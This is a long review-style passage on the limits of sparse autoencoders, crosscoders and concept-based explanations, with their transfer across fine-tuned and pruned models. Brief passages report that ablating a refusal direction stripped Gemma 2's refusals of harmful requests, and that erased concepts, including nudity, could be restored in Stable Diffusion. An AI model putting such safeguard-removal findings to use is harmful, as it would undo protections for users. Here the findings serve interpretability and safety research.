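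The researchers also designed SpaDE, an SAE that measures the distance from an activation to a set of learned reference points and gives weight to the nearest ones. It perfectly isolated both clusters in the first test. On DINOv2, it had the most specific latents for ten classes of image, including perfect ones for French horns and petrol pumps. But these SAEs had only 200 latents, and the tests used concepts that exclude one another, unlike most concepts in text. SpaDE also makes its own assumption, that distance separates concepts, and it can produce latents that are too narrow.

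Someone who borrows two TopK SAEs trained with different seeds might therefore not find what both miss. An SAE of another type, trained on the same layer, would be a better check.

### Structure in the data and units of the model

Changing the architecture may not be enough if the training signal is the problem. Chughtai and Bushnaq (2025) argue in *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* that a dictionary fitted to one layer's activations is likely to describe patterns in those activations, and that these patterns may not be the units the model computes with.

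Their first example is a model that takes two numbers and treats them as independent, although every pair in the data falls on a complicated curve. An SAE could learn a latent for each segment of the curve. The latents would describe the data accurately, but nothing in the model would use them.

A dictionary can also lack directions that the model does use. In another example, ten neurons together approximate the function x². The next layer uses only one direction in this ten-dimensional space, the combination that gives x². This direction does not stand out in the activations, so a dictionary trained on them would probably not include it.

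The third example uses coloured shapes, as Leask and colleagues do. Later layers may use colour and shape separately or treat "blue square" as a unit, and the activations could be the same in both cases. An SAE selects the sparser description, but there is no reason to expect the model to compute with it. Bushnaq, in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, goes further and argues that a model's features need not form a dictionary for its activations.

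Readers of the post raised several objections:

- **Interventions can separate the two kinds of feature.** Researchers can change a latent's strength and see whether the output changes as expected. Chughtai and Bushnaq accept that this gives some evidence about causes. But a direction that is merely close to the one the model uses would also change the output, and researchers often don't know exactly what the right change would be.

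- **A layer's activations are still a good place to start.** One reader pointed out that they contain all the information the model needs for its prediction, and thought that the criticisms were good but did not justify the title. Chughtai and Bushnaq agreed that they had no knockdown argument, which is why the title says "may be".

- **A readable translation is useful even if the units are wrong.** If an SAE finds "red square" and "red circle", a reader knows that the model represents red things, and can add up the effects of the two latents. Chughtai and Bushnaq replied that the same defence would apply to individual neurons, which lose no information. The reader answered that neurons are much harder to understand, and that knowing which concepts a model represents would be valuable even without knowing how it divides them up.

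The last exchange suggests the argument matters less to someone who only wants to know whether a concept is present. They would still need a dictionary that covers the concept, and the same reader thought incomplete coverage was the biggest problem with SAEs.

Another possible answer is to train SAEs so that the model's predictions stay the same when the SAEs' reconstructions replace the activations, as in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). These SAEs preserved more of the model's performance with fewer latents, and their latents were no harder to interpret. But Apollo Research acknowledges on its page about the work that a reconstruction could produce the same output through different computations in the later layers, so the researchers also penalised errors in those layers. Chughtai and Bushnaq think such methods are a step in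 the right direction but doubt that the current versions solve all of their examples.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

If a dictionary can describe structure in the text alone, it should work on a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights, then checked how well automatic labels predicted the activity of a sample of latents from each SAE.

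For the larger models, the labels were about as accurate for the random versions as for the trained ones, and reconstruction scores were often similar. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a new random vector each time a token appeared. The labels then did little better than chance.

A random network still gives each word a fairly consistent activation, so an SAE can learn a latent for the word and a label can describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every layer. Latents from trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if training produces more abstract concepts. The usual scores do not measure this difference. Stability across seeds is a better check, because Gerasimov and colleagues found that most of the stable latents disappeared when they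 repeated their experiment on a random GPT-2.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, made the dictionary random instead of the network. They trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B in which the decoder directions or the encoder weights stayed at their random starting values. In a third version, the directions could move, but only within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of where they began. For a BatchTopK SAE, they summarise the results as follows:

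| Measure | Partly random SAE | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy of labels | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting known concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

These scores are therefore weak evidence of whether an SAE has found the model's own directions. The partly random SAEs also learned a good deal, so the scores do not show that training achieves nothing. An SAE with fixed directions can still learn when each latent should be active, and label accuracy depends on that. The limit of 0.8 is also looser than it sounds, because a direction that starts perpendicular to a concept can still reach a similarity of 0.6 to it.

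A test on artificial activations gives more direct evidence that an SAE can score well and still miss concepts. Korznikov and colleagues created 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE with the same number of latents. All four explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

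### What an unmatched latent is evidence of

TopK did best in that test, but on GPT-2 it was less stable across seeds than JumpReLU. Although the two experiments use very different data, together they suggest that the more stable design may not be the more accurate one. Instability also doesn't prove that a dictionary is wrong, because two dictionaries can describe the same activations equally well without sharing any latents.

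Suppose a model uses many directions within one plane. One SAE has latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another has them at 60, 180 and 300. Each can rebuild any vector in the plane exactly from at most two latents with positive weights. The closest directions in the two SAEs have a cosine similarity of only 0.5, so none would count as shared. A concept at 60 degrees has its own latent in the second SAE, while the first needs two latents to represent it.

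Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2. The unstable latents rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same part of the activation space in every run. In the researchers' artificial data, where 20 of 100 concepts were squeezed into two dimensions, the SAEs found different latents for those 20 with each seed but recovered the other 80 almost perfectly. This shows that crowding can cause instability, but not that it causes all the instability in real models.

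Removing the unstable latents in GPT-2 also did much less damage on average to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing stable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable latents to allow for their lower frequency. Fragments of words were mentioned in 39% of the unstable latents' labels, compared with 11% for stable latents. Because the damage was averaged, a rare concept could still matter a lot in a few texts.

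Similar directions do not guarantee similar effects either. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) compares how a model's output changes when researchers remove each of two matched latents. On DINOv2, the share of pairs with matching effects rose from layer 6 to layer 11, so the same similarity threshold can be a better indicator of matching effects at one layer than at another.

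If a borrowed SAE has no latent for a concept, that is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, because training with another seed might have produced such a latent. Combining several runs can help, but the result depends on which latents the researchers keep. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from many runs and built a new SAE of the original size from those that recurred most often. It was more stable and explained almost as much variance. But a concept with a latent in only one or two runs would be among the first left out.

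## Dictionaries carried from one model to another

The experiments so far change a dictionary's text, size or training and keep the model fixed. Developers also reuse a dictionary after changing the model. They fine-tune a base model into an assistant, or remove some of its weights so that it takes less compute to run, and then use the original model's SAE to interpret the altered one. This avoids training a new SAE for every version of a model, and there is decent evidence that it often works.

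### From a base model to a chat model

Much of that evidence comes from *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*. For three pairs of models, the researchers trained one SAE on the base model and one on the chat model, both with text from the Pile. They then tried both SAEs on the chat model:

| Chat model | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
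| Mistral 7B | Chat model | 101 | 69.2% | 99.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Base model | 126 | 60.9% | 98.9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Chat model | 27 | 76.1% | 95.8% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | Base model | 18 | 59.2% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Chat model | 60 | 79.1% | 99.4% |
| Gemma 1 2B | Base model | 219 | −1,499% | 25.3% |

For Mistral and Qwen, the base SAEs score about as well as the chat SAEs on loss recovered, although they explain less variance. Transfer fails completely for Gemma, whose chat weights are unusually far from its base weights.

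These figures exclude fewer than 1% of tokens, many of them start-of-text tokens, whose activations are extremely large. With those tokens included, the Mistral base SAE explained only 32.2% of the variance. Training it further on 5 million tokens raised this to 65.4%, close to the 69.4% of an SAE trained from scratch on 800 million. The researchers did not check whether the further-trained SAE's latents were as easy to interpret.

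The "loss recovered" metric also makes both SAEs look better than they are. On Mistral's own replies to about 50 instructions, the model's loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat SAE and 0.49 with the base SAE, yet both SAEs scored above 97% on the metric.

Fine-tuning for a single task gives similarly mixed results. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, a course project that followed up the work on chat models, applied a base model's SAE to a version of Mistral 7B fine-tuned on mathematics. Explained variance fell from 68% to 58%, but the reconstructions harmed predictions hardly more than in the base model. For a Gemma model fine-tuned on Python code, the base model's SAE failed, though about 10% of the sampled latents were still active on much the same tokens. Both tests used the SAEs' original training text, where new concepts from mathematics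 or code would rarely appear.

How well a dictionary transfers can also depend on the layer's depth. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports good transfer to the instruction-tuned version of Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, at every layer tested except the deepest.

### Feature drift

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, propose that transfer works because fine-tuning mostly changes when a model uses its existing concepts and adds few new ones. The base model's dictionary would then still have suitable entries for the chat model, but different entries would be active.

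Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with 65,536 latents were trained on six base models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Switching from web text to conversations raised the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by about 5%, and switching from the base model to the chat model added only another 2–3%. As in the refusal experiment on Qwen, the text mattered more than the version of the model.

The two models might simply have similar activations, so the researchers looked at tokens where the cosine similarity between the models' activations was below 0.9, roughly 13% to 17% of the total. Of the latents active in either model on these tokens, only 10% to 50% were active in both. The SAE's squared error on the chat activation was 30% to 70% of the squared distance between the two models' activations. The SAE therefore captured something about the chat model that the base activation lacked, but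 its error could also contain much of what fine-tuning added.

Galichin and colleagues then tested refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They approximated the refusal direction by combining the directions of the 64 base-SAE latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful instructions. The combined direction had a cosine similarity of 0.51 with the refusal direction, while 64 random directions would reach at most about 0.17. Removing the combined direction from the chat model cut safe responses to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as much as removing the refusal direction itself. Latents chosen by their activity in the base model did much worse, and only 5 of the 64 were in both sets.

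The chat model thus seems to refuse partly through directions already in the base dictionary. It is less clear whether fine-tuning also added a direction, because a similarity of 0.51 leaves 74% of the refusal direction's squared length unexplained. The 64 latents could capture enough of refusal to switch it off but still miss a part that fine-tuning added.

### What a similar error can hide

If fine-tuning adds a rare concept, the FVU will hardly change. In the earlier example, missing a concept as rare as Arabic script added less than 0.0005 to the FVU, far less than the changes Galichin and colleagues measured. A comparison with an SAE trained on the chat model may not help, because that SAE could also lack a latent for the concept. Both errors would then include the same small amount, and the base SAE would appear to transfer perfectly.

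Pruned models provide a more drastic example. Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, while a method called Wanda also considers the size of the inputs that each weight multiplies. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, applied public SAEs for the intact models to layer 12 of pruned ones. With half of the weights removed, they found:

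| Model | Pruning | FVU | L0 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | None | 0.011 | 11.4 | 64 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Wanda | 0.024 | 11.0 | 34,020 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Magnitude | 0.077 | 4.5 | over 1 million |
| Gemma 2 2B | None | 0.267 | 89.4 | 410 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Wanda | 0.373 | 111.9 | 904 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Magnitude | 0.533 | 57.9 | 303,290 |

Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens among which a model is choosing, so lower is better. (The researchers consider the figure for the intact Gemma 2 anomalously high.)

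Borobia and colleagues conclude that existing SAEs remain usable after Wanda pruning, at least up to moderate levels. But judging by its perplexity, Gemma 3 can barely predict text after Wanda pruning, even though its FVU is less than a tenth of the intact Gemma 2's. Some of the damage probably occurs after layer 12, where this SAE can't detect it. A few very large directions that survive pruning could also account for most of the variance. In either case, a low FVU does not show that the model still works as it did when the SAE's latents were labeled.

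Borobia and colleagues also trained new SAEs on the pruned models. For Gemma 3 with half of its weights removed by Wanda, only 31% of the original latents had a match in the new SAE. The fifth of latents that were active least often matched 65% of the time, and the fifth active most often matched less than 1% of the time. They interpret this as pruning sparing specialised concepts. But the SAEs they compared seem to have started from the same random seed. A rarely active latent gets little training and may stay close to its starting direction in both SAEs, so the two would match regardless of the effect of pruning.

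A lower FVU can even go with a less useful dictionary. Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to distinguish AI-generated text from human writing. They then adapted Gemma Scope SAEs to the same texts, using activations from either the base model or the fine-tuned one, and trained a simple classifier on each set of latents:

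| SAEs adapted to | FVU | F1, familiar kinds of text | F1, unfamiliar text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 11–15% | 92.6 | 92.2 |
| Fine-tuned model | 3–5% | 97.5 | 76.1 |

The base-model SAEs reconstructed activations much less accurately but were far better at detecting unfamiliar generated text. On another test set, the F1 scores were about equal, but with false alarms held to 5%, the base-model version caught 85.5% of generated texts and the other version caught 61.5%.

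The fine-tuned model scored only 75.2 on the unfamiliar text, so its SAEs mostly reproduced the model's weakness. The model's activations also seem to have become simpler, since its SAE at layer 22 used about 7 latents per token, compared with 74 for the base model's. The experiment shows that choosing a dictionary by FVU can lead to the wrong choice, but not how well a base model's dictionary explains a fine-tuned model, because each SAE was used on the model it was adapted to.

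### One dictionary for two models

Researchers can also train a single dictionary on both models, using a network called a crosscoder. For each token, its encoder reads the activations of both models and computes one set of weights, f₁ to fₘ. Every latent has a separate direction for each model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, write the two reconstructions as

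x̂_base = b_base + f₁d₁,base + … + fₘdₘ,base

x̂_chat = b_chat + f₁d₁,chat + … + fₘdₘ,chat

These directions can have any length, which indicates how much the latent contributes to each model. To compare the lengths, the researchers calculate

½ [1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖)]

The score is 0.5 if the lengths are equal and 1 if the base direction has length zero. Latents that score above 0.9 are called chat-only, and earlier work treated them as concepts that fine-tuning had introduced.

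Many latents that look specific to the chat model are artefacts of the training loss. Early crosscoders add a sparsity penalty proportional to f(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_chat‖) for each latent, and Minder and colleagues describe two ways this penalty can make a shared concept look specific to the chat model.

**Complete shrinkage** happens when the concept is weaker in the base model. Suppose f is 1, the concept's true strength is a, and training sets the length n to minimise (a − n)² + n. The best length is a − 0.5, or zero if a is below 0.5. A concept with strength 2 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model gets lengths of 1.5 and 0, so it looks chat-only. Its contribution to the base model ends up in the reconstruction error.

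**Latent decoupling** happens when the crosscoder uses different latents for the same concept in each model. One shared latent with two directions of length 1 has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent, each with a direction of length 1, have the same total penalty, so the loss does not favor the shared latent. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, with identical directions, in their crosscoder.

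Latent Scaling detects both shrinkage and decoupling by testing how well a supposedly chat-only latent fits the base model's activations. For each model, it finds the factor β that scales the latent's contribution to best fit that model's activations, then takes the ratio β_base/β_chat. A ratio near 0 means that the latent is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it. Fitting the latent to only the reconstruction errors reveals shrinkage, and fitting it to only the reconstructions reveals decoupling.

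### The BatchTopK repair

BatchTopK replaces the penalty on length with a limit on the number of active latents. This removes the direct pressure to shrink a weak base direction to zero. It also discourages splitting a shared concept between two latents, because the split would use two of the allowed active latents when one would be enough.

Minder and colleagues trained both kinds of crosscoder on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, with an L0 of 100. The early kind produced 3,176 chat-only latents, most of which failed the Latent Scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder produced fewer, but most of them passed.

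The researchers then added latents to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and compared the predictions with those of the unmodified chat model. They used the 3,176 BatchTopK latents that scored highest for being chat-only. Over the first nine tokens measured in each response, the top half of these latents closed 50% of the gap between the predictions and the bottom half closed 6%. For the early crosscoder, the same ranking didn't identify the latents that closed more of the gap, but Latent Scaling did.

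Some BatchTopK latents were for false statements by the user, questions about the model's feelings and several reasons for refusing. But the dictionary still missed much of the difference between the models. Adding all its latents closed 78% of the gap over the first nine tokens but only 59% over whole responses, where the part the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more.

The repair also doesn't establish whether fine-tuning creates concepts or reuses them. If the chat model uses one of the base model's directions in new situations, the base model's activations in those situations won't contain it, so the latent will look chat-only. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish this reuse from a new concept.

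Any crosscoder favors shared concepts, because a latent that helps reconstruct both models' activations reduces the error twice. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) counters this by reserving some latents for each model. On artificial data with 2,048 concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this method recovered more of the exclusive concepts but usually gave more false positives. When used to compare Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, it found a Llama latent for American exceptionalism and several Qwen latents for pro-China narratives. A standard crosscoder found only one broad latent for pro-China narratives.

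Narrow fine-tuning is harder still, because its effects on activations can be small and rare. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, therefore add a loss on the difference between the two models:

‖(x_tuned − x_base) − (D_tuned − D_base)z‖²

where only latents outside a reserved shared group count. Explained variance stayed within about 1–2% of the standard crosscoder's. But the new version found latents that controlled the trained behaviour in ten models with known changes, while existing crosscoders did not find comparable ones.

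Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) use an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) to transfer an SAE's weights between models of different sizes in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*. They found that small and large models have very similar representations, so developers could save compute by training SAEs on the small one. Jiralerspong and Bricken used the same kind of map to check their exclusive latents. Many of these latents had effects in one model that the map could not reproduce in the other, so some concepts may not transfer even when two models' representations are similar overall.

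### Keeping the dictionary frozen on purpose

One clear advantage of borrowing a frozen SAE instead of training a new one is that its latent activations differ only if its input has changed. Two SAEs trained separately can also differ because of their random seeds.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) uses this to follow Gemma 3 1B through training on four tasks, including logical reasoning, mathematics and refusal. After training on 2,000 logic examples, layer 22 activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 with the originals, while the similarity of the SAE's latent activations had fallen to 0.557. At layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.874.

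The contrast is less striking than it looks, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine similarity of 0.96 still differ by a vector 28% as long as either, which could move many latents across their thresholds. Chopra doesn't test how far the latents would move after a random change of the same size. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) links latents more closely to behaviour. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, found that the largest shifts affected a small subset of latents, and connected those latents to mathematical ability by setting them to zero.

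A frozen dictionary can describe a change only with its old entries. Chopra found that 40% of the layer 22 latents most disrupted by the logic training had labels related to code, although the task involved none, and that others concerned unrelated trivia. Chopra takes this as evidence that fine-tuning disturbs unrelated concepts. The dictionary might instead lack an entry for the new direction and activate nearby entries, as Dorrell's SAE did when it activated a beach latent on indented code. The effect of dictionary size fits this explanation. For training on tool use, the share of unrelated latents at layer 22 fell from 42.5% with 16,384 entries to 12% with 262,144. Chopra reports no reconstruction error for the fine-tuned models, so the amount of change outside the dictionary is unknown.

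Concept erasure raises the reverse problem. The dictionary is known to cover the original model, and the question is what an edit removed. Shi, Wei and colleagues studied edits that stop the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.4 from drawing a chosen concept in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (2026). They trained SAEs only on the original model and selected 30 latents whose response to the concept had weakened after the edit. They then added the original response along those latents to the edited model's activations and checked whether the concept reappeared.

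Erased concepts reappeared in 40 of 67 combinations of concept and erasure method, counting success under either of two rules for choosing layers. This happened in 26 of the 28 cases involving objects or nudity, but only 14 of the 39 involving artistic styles or copyrighted characters and logos. The researchers call these results exploratory because they reused test scenes while developing the method. In a fresh test with cats, the concept reappeared in 7 of 48 images, compared with none for random latents.

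A success shows that the edited model can still respond to the old direction, but not that it kept the concept, because the added direction carries information from the original model and can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. A failure shows only that the directions and strengths tested didn't work. For styles, some failures came from the choice of latents. When Shi and colleagues used no dictionary and instead added the average difference between activations with and without the style, their success rate rose from 24% to 37%. This brought back the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, which the SAE directions had mostly failed to restore.

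## Human concept lists and borrowed encoders

Human concept lists consist of directions derived from labelled examples. The direction that best restored Van Gogh's brushwork to Stable Diffusion came from such examples rather than from a learned dictionary. But these lists can include only the concepts that somebody thought of, and the choice of examples can greatly affect the explanation.

### A direction from labelled examples

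*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced a widely used method called Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). It can test, for example, whether an image classifier is sensitive to stripes when it recognises zebras.

To find a concept activation vector for stripes, the analyst collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the unit vector v perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the activations from the striped pictures.

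The next step uses pictures of zebras. For each picture x with activation f(x), the analyst calculates how fast the network's zebra score h would rise if the activation moved slightly along v:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

For example, if the gradient ∇h is (2, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), S is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Only the sign counts, so a concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every picture gets the maximum score of 1.

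Training on any two groups of pictures produces a vector, even if both groups are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and keep a concept only if its scores consistently differ from 0.5. At one layer, this check removed a false result in which dots seemed important for zebras.

They also tested TCAV on networks whose behaviour they could check. They wrote captions such as "cab" on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. Removing the captions showed whether each network had relied on the picture or the words, and the TCAV scores for cabs and cucumbers closely matched these results. But the researchers already knew that the picture and the caption were the two concepts to test, so the experiment supports using TCAV to compare listed concepts but doesn't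 show that it can reveal a missing one.

The vector can also pick up things that the examples happen to share. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a "CEO" vector, the three most similar showed pinstripes, perhaps because CEOs often wear suits.

They acknowledge that no such translation will cover every human concept. In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) warn that several listed concepts may each be mildly related to a prediction while the most important one remains undiscovered. They therefore also discuss a completeness score for the whole list.

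### A label for each neuron

Unlike TCAV, which starts with a concept and looks for its direction, *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) starts with a neuron and looks for its concept. It needs more detailed labels because it compares the parts of an image where a neuron is active with the parts that show each concept. Its dataset, Broden, combines several image collections and covers nearly 1,200 objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. People or software had marked most of these pixel by pixel.

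In an image network, each neuron of this kind produces a map of its activity across the picture. The method finds the threshold that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions in the dataset, enlarges the map to the size of the picture and marks the region above the threshold. It then compares this region with the region labelled for each concept:

IoU = (pixels in both regions) / (pixels in either region)

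The researchers total the pixels over the whole dataset, then divide the number that the neuron and the concept share by the number that either covers. This ratio is the intersection over union (IoU). If a neuron marks 100 pixels, a concept covers 100 and they share 8, the IoU is 8/192, or about 0.042. A neuron counts as a detector for a concept if the IoU is above 0.04, so this neuron just qualifies. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the label with the highest IoU.

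Bau and colleagues note that a neuron matching a concept absent from Broden will score badly, however clear the concept is to a person. They asked human raters to judge labels for the neurons that people could interpret in a scene classifier. The raters accepted 71% of the method's labels at the fifth layer but only 37% at the first. For labels that people had written for the same neurons, they accepted 91% at the fifth layer and 82% at the first. The researchers attribute the method's poor first-layer result to Broden's limited range of colours and textures.

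The method can also miss concepts that are on the list. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the activations of a layer with 256 neurons, which mixes the neurons without losing information. The number of concepts with a matching neuron fell by 80%. They conclude that the original neurons are special, since random directions are much harder to label. The test also shows that a concept can be fully recoverable from a layer that has no neuron matching it.

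### One model, two sets of labelled images

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) tested how much an explanation depends on the labelled images used to produce it, usually called the probe dataset. They took a network trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene and explained it twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal. Both collections are part of Broden and have labels for objects and their parts. Because the network was the same each time, any difference had to come from the explanation.

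Their simplest method fits a linear model that predicts the network's answer from the objects labelled in each picture, with a penalty that keeps the number of objects small. These were the most important concepts for four scenes:

| Scene | Explanation using ADE20k | Explanation using Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
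| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |
| Legislative chamber | seat, chair, pedestal, flag, witness stand | microphone, book, paper |

Missing labels can't explain all of these differences. Pascal has a grandstand label, but it appears in the explanation of car showrooms and not in the one for hockey arenas. The pictures also differ. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20k images, so Pascal gives a linear model far more chances to associate dogs with a scene. The ADE20k explanations look more sensible here, but that doesn't prove that the network uses goals or scoreboards.

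Network Dissection's labels also changed with the collection used. Ramaswamy and colleagues labelled 123 neurons with both ADE20k and Pascal, and 60 received very different labels. One neuron was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20k and a horse detector with Pascal. The label from one collection usually scored below the 0.04 threshold on the other, so the differences probably don't arise just because a neuron can respond to more than one thing.

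For TCAV, they used each of the two collections to compute a vector for each of 32 concepts that were common enough in both. The vectors detected their concepts quite well, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1, and for "rock" it was slightly negative. Many different directions can separate the same two groups of pictures, so a low similarity doesn't prove that the vectors detect different things. The difference in direction still matters for TCAV, because its score depends on the vector's direction, not on how well the classifier works.

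Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data, but admit that few suitable collections exist. They tested each method in only one setting, so the size of the effect could differ in other networks. The problem is similar to that of SAEs trained on the wrong text, except that here the labels stay fixed.

### Concepts that are harder to detect than the answer

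An explanation that a network recognised a bedroom by its bed assumes that the network can detect beds. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this assumption by training linear classifiers for the concepts on features from a standard image network. They measured performance by average precision, adjusted for how common each concept or scene is. The median score was 7.6% for Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scenes they are supposed to explain. In a second comparison, the median was 2.3% for the visual attributes of birds and 65.9% for the species.

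The problem also affected the concepts chosen for particular explanations. For each of ten random scenes, the researchers took the five concepts ranked most important by another method. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to detect than the scene itself. Bathrooms scored 43.3%, and all five of their concepts scored lower, from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors.

A network that can barely detect screen doors probably doesn't use them to recognise bathrooms. It may use something that often appears with them, such as tiles or a certain kind of light, but an explanation based on a list without that concept would name screen doors instead. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest using only concepts that are easier to detect than the class the network predicts. They describe this as necessary but not sufficient, because a network can represent an easy concept without using it.

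A longer list reduces the chance of a gap but can produce an explanation that people can't use. The researchers asked 125 people recruited online to find the listed concepts in pictures and then use an explanation to predict which of four scenes the model had chosen:

| Explanation | Concepts found | Correct predictions | Median time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
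| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example pictures, no concepts | – | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

The concepts were hardly more useful than a few example pictures. When participants could choose how many concepts an explanation showed, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% preferred 64. The researchers therefore recommend showing at most 32 concepts in each explanation, though the full list of concepts can be longer. But most participants had little experience with machine learning, and a developer looking for a fault might accept a longer explanation.

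### Borrowing CLIP's vocabulary

Collecting examples for every concept takes a lot of work. CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on captioned pictures, offers a way to avoid this because it maps both pictures and phrases to vectors in the same space.

Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023), in *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, make this vocabulary available to image models that never saw any text. They run the same pictures through the model and through CLIP's image encoder, which gives two vectors for each picture, f(x) and c(x). They then find the matrix W and constant vector b that minimise the average of

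‖Wf(x) + b − c(x)‖²

over pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection. To test whether the model represents "red food", for example, they compute the cosine similarity between Wf(x) + b and CLIP's vector for that phrase. After fitting the map once, they can test any number of phrases without new examples.

The results show that a good deal carries over. A model trained without labels sorted pictures into 17 broad categories with 85% accuracy using CLIP's vectors for the category names. On a few tasks, models with a map did better than CLIP, although they were much smaller and were trained on far fewer pictures.

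### What the map leaves out

The fit rewards accurate prediction of CLIP's vectors, not preservation of the model's own features. ResNet-50, one of the models tested, describes a picture with 2,048 numbers, while the version of CLIP used here has 512. A map from 2,048 dimensions to 512 sends at least 1,536 independent directions to zero. If u is one of them, then

W(f(x) + u) + b = Wf(x) + b

so a concept along u has no effect on the explanation, even if the model's answer depends on it.

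The fit also determines which directions the map drops. If the strength of one feature is uncorrelated, across the training pictures, with the model's other features and with all of CLIP's numbers, the best weights on that feature are exactly zero.

The usual measure of fit, R², does not detect this kind of loss. R² is the share of the variation in CLIP's vectors that the map predicts, and it was above 0.6 for many pairs of models. Even with an R² of 1, the model could have features that the map ignores.

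Moayeri and colleagues show how much the training objective matters by fitting a second kind of map, trained to classify ImageNet pictures instead of predicting CLIP's image vectors. It did about 5% better than the first on tasks related to ImageNet and 11% worse on unrelated ones. They explain that such a map can lose anything irrelevant to the chosen classes.

A map can also add concepts that the model lacks. If a model has a feature for huskies but none for snow, and most huskies in the training pictures are in snow, the best prediction of CLIP's vector includes some snow for every picture of a husky. The explanation could then mention snow for a picture of a husky in a living room.

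Even a perfect map could express only what CLIP represents. Most of the models were barely better than chance at recognising digits, and Moayeri and colleagues conclude that the models don't represent what distinguishes one digit from another. But CLIP also did poorly on handwritten digits, and the researchers fitted the map on ImageNet, where digits matter little. The failure could therefore come from the model, the map or CLIP. A linear probe trained on the model's own features would help to show which.

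Colours gave mixed results. Most models named colours better than CLIP did, but the test had only 11 pictures, each a plain patch of one colour. On photographs with 28 labelled attributes, colours seemed the least reliable attributes and parts of objects the most. CLIP's text encoder also often ignores negation, so the researchers searched for a cat that was not indoors by testing "cat" and "indoors" separately.

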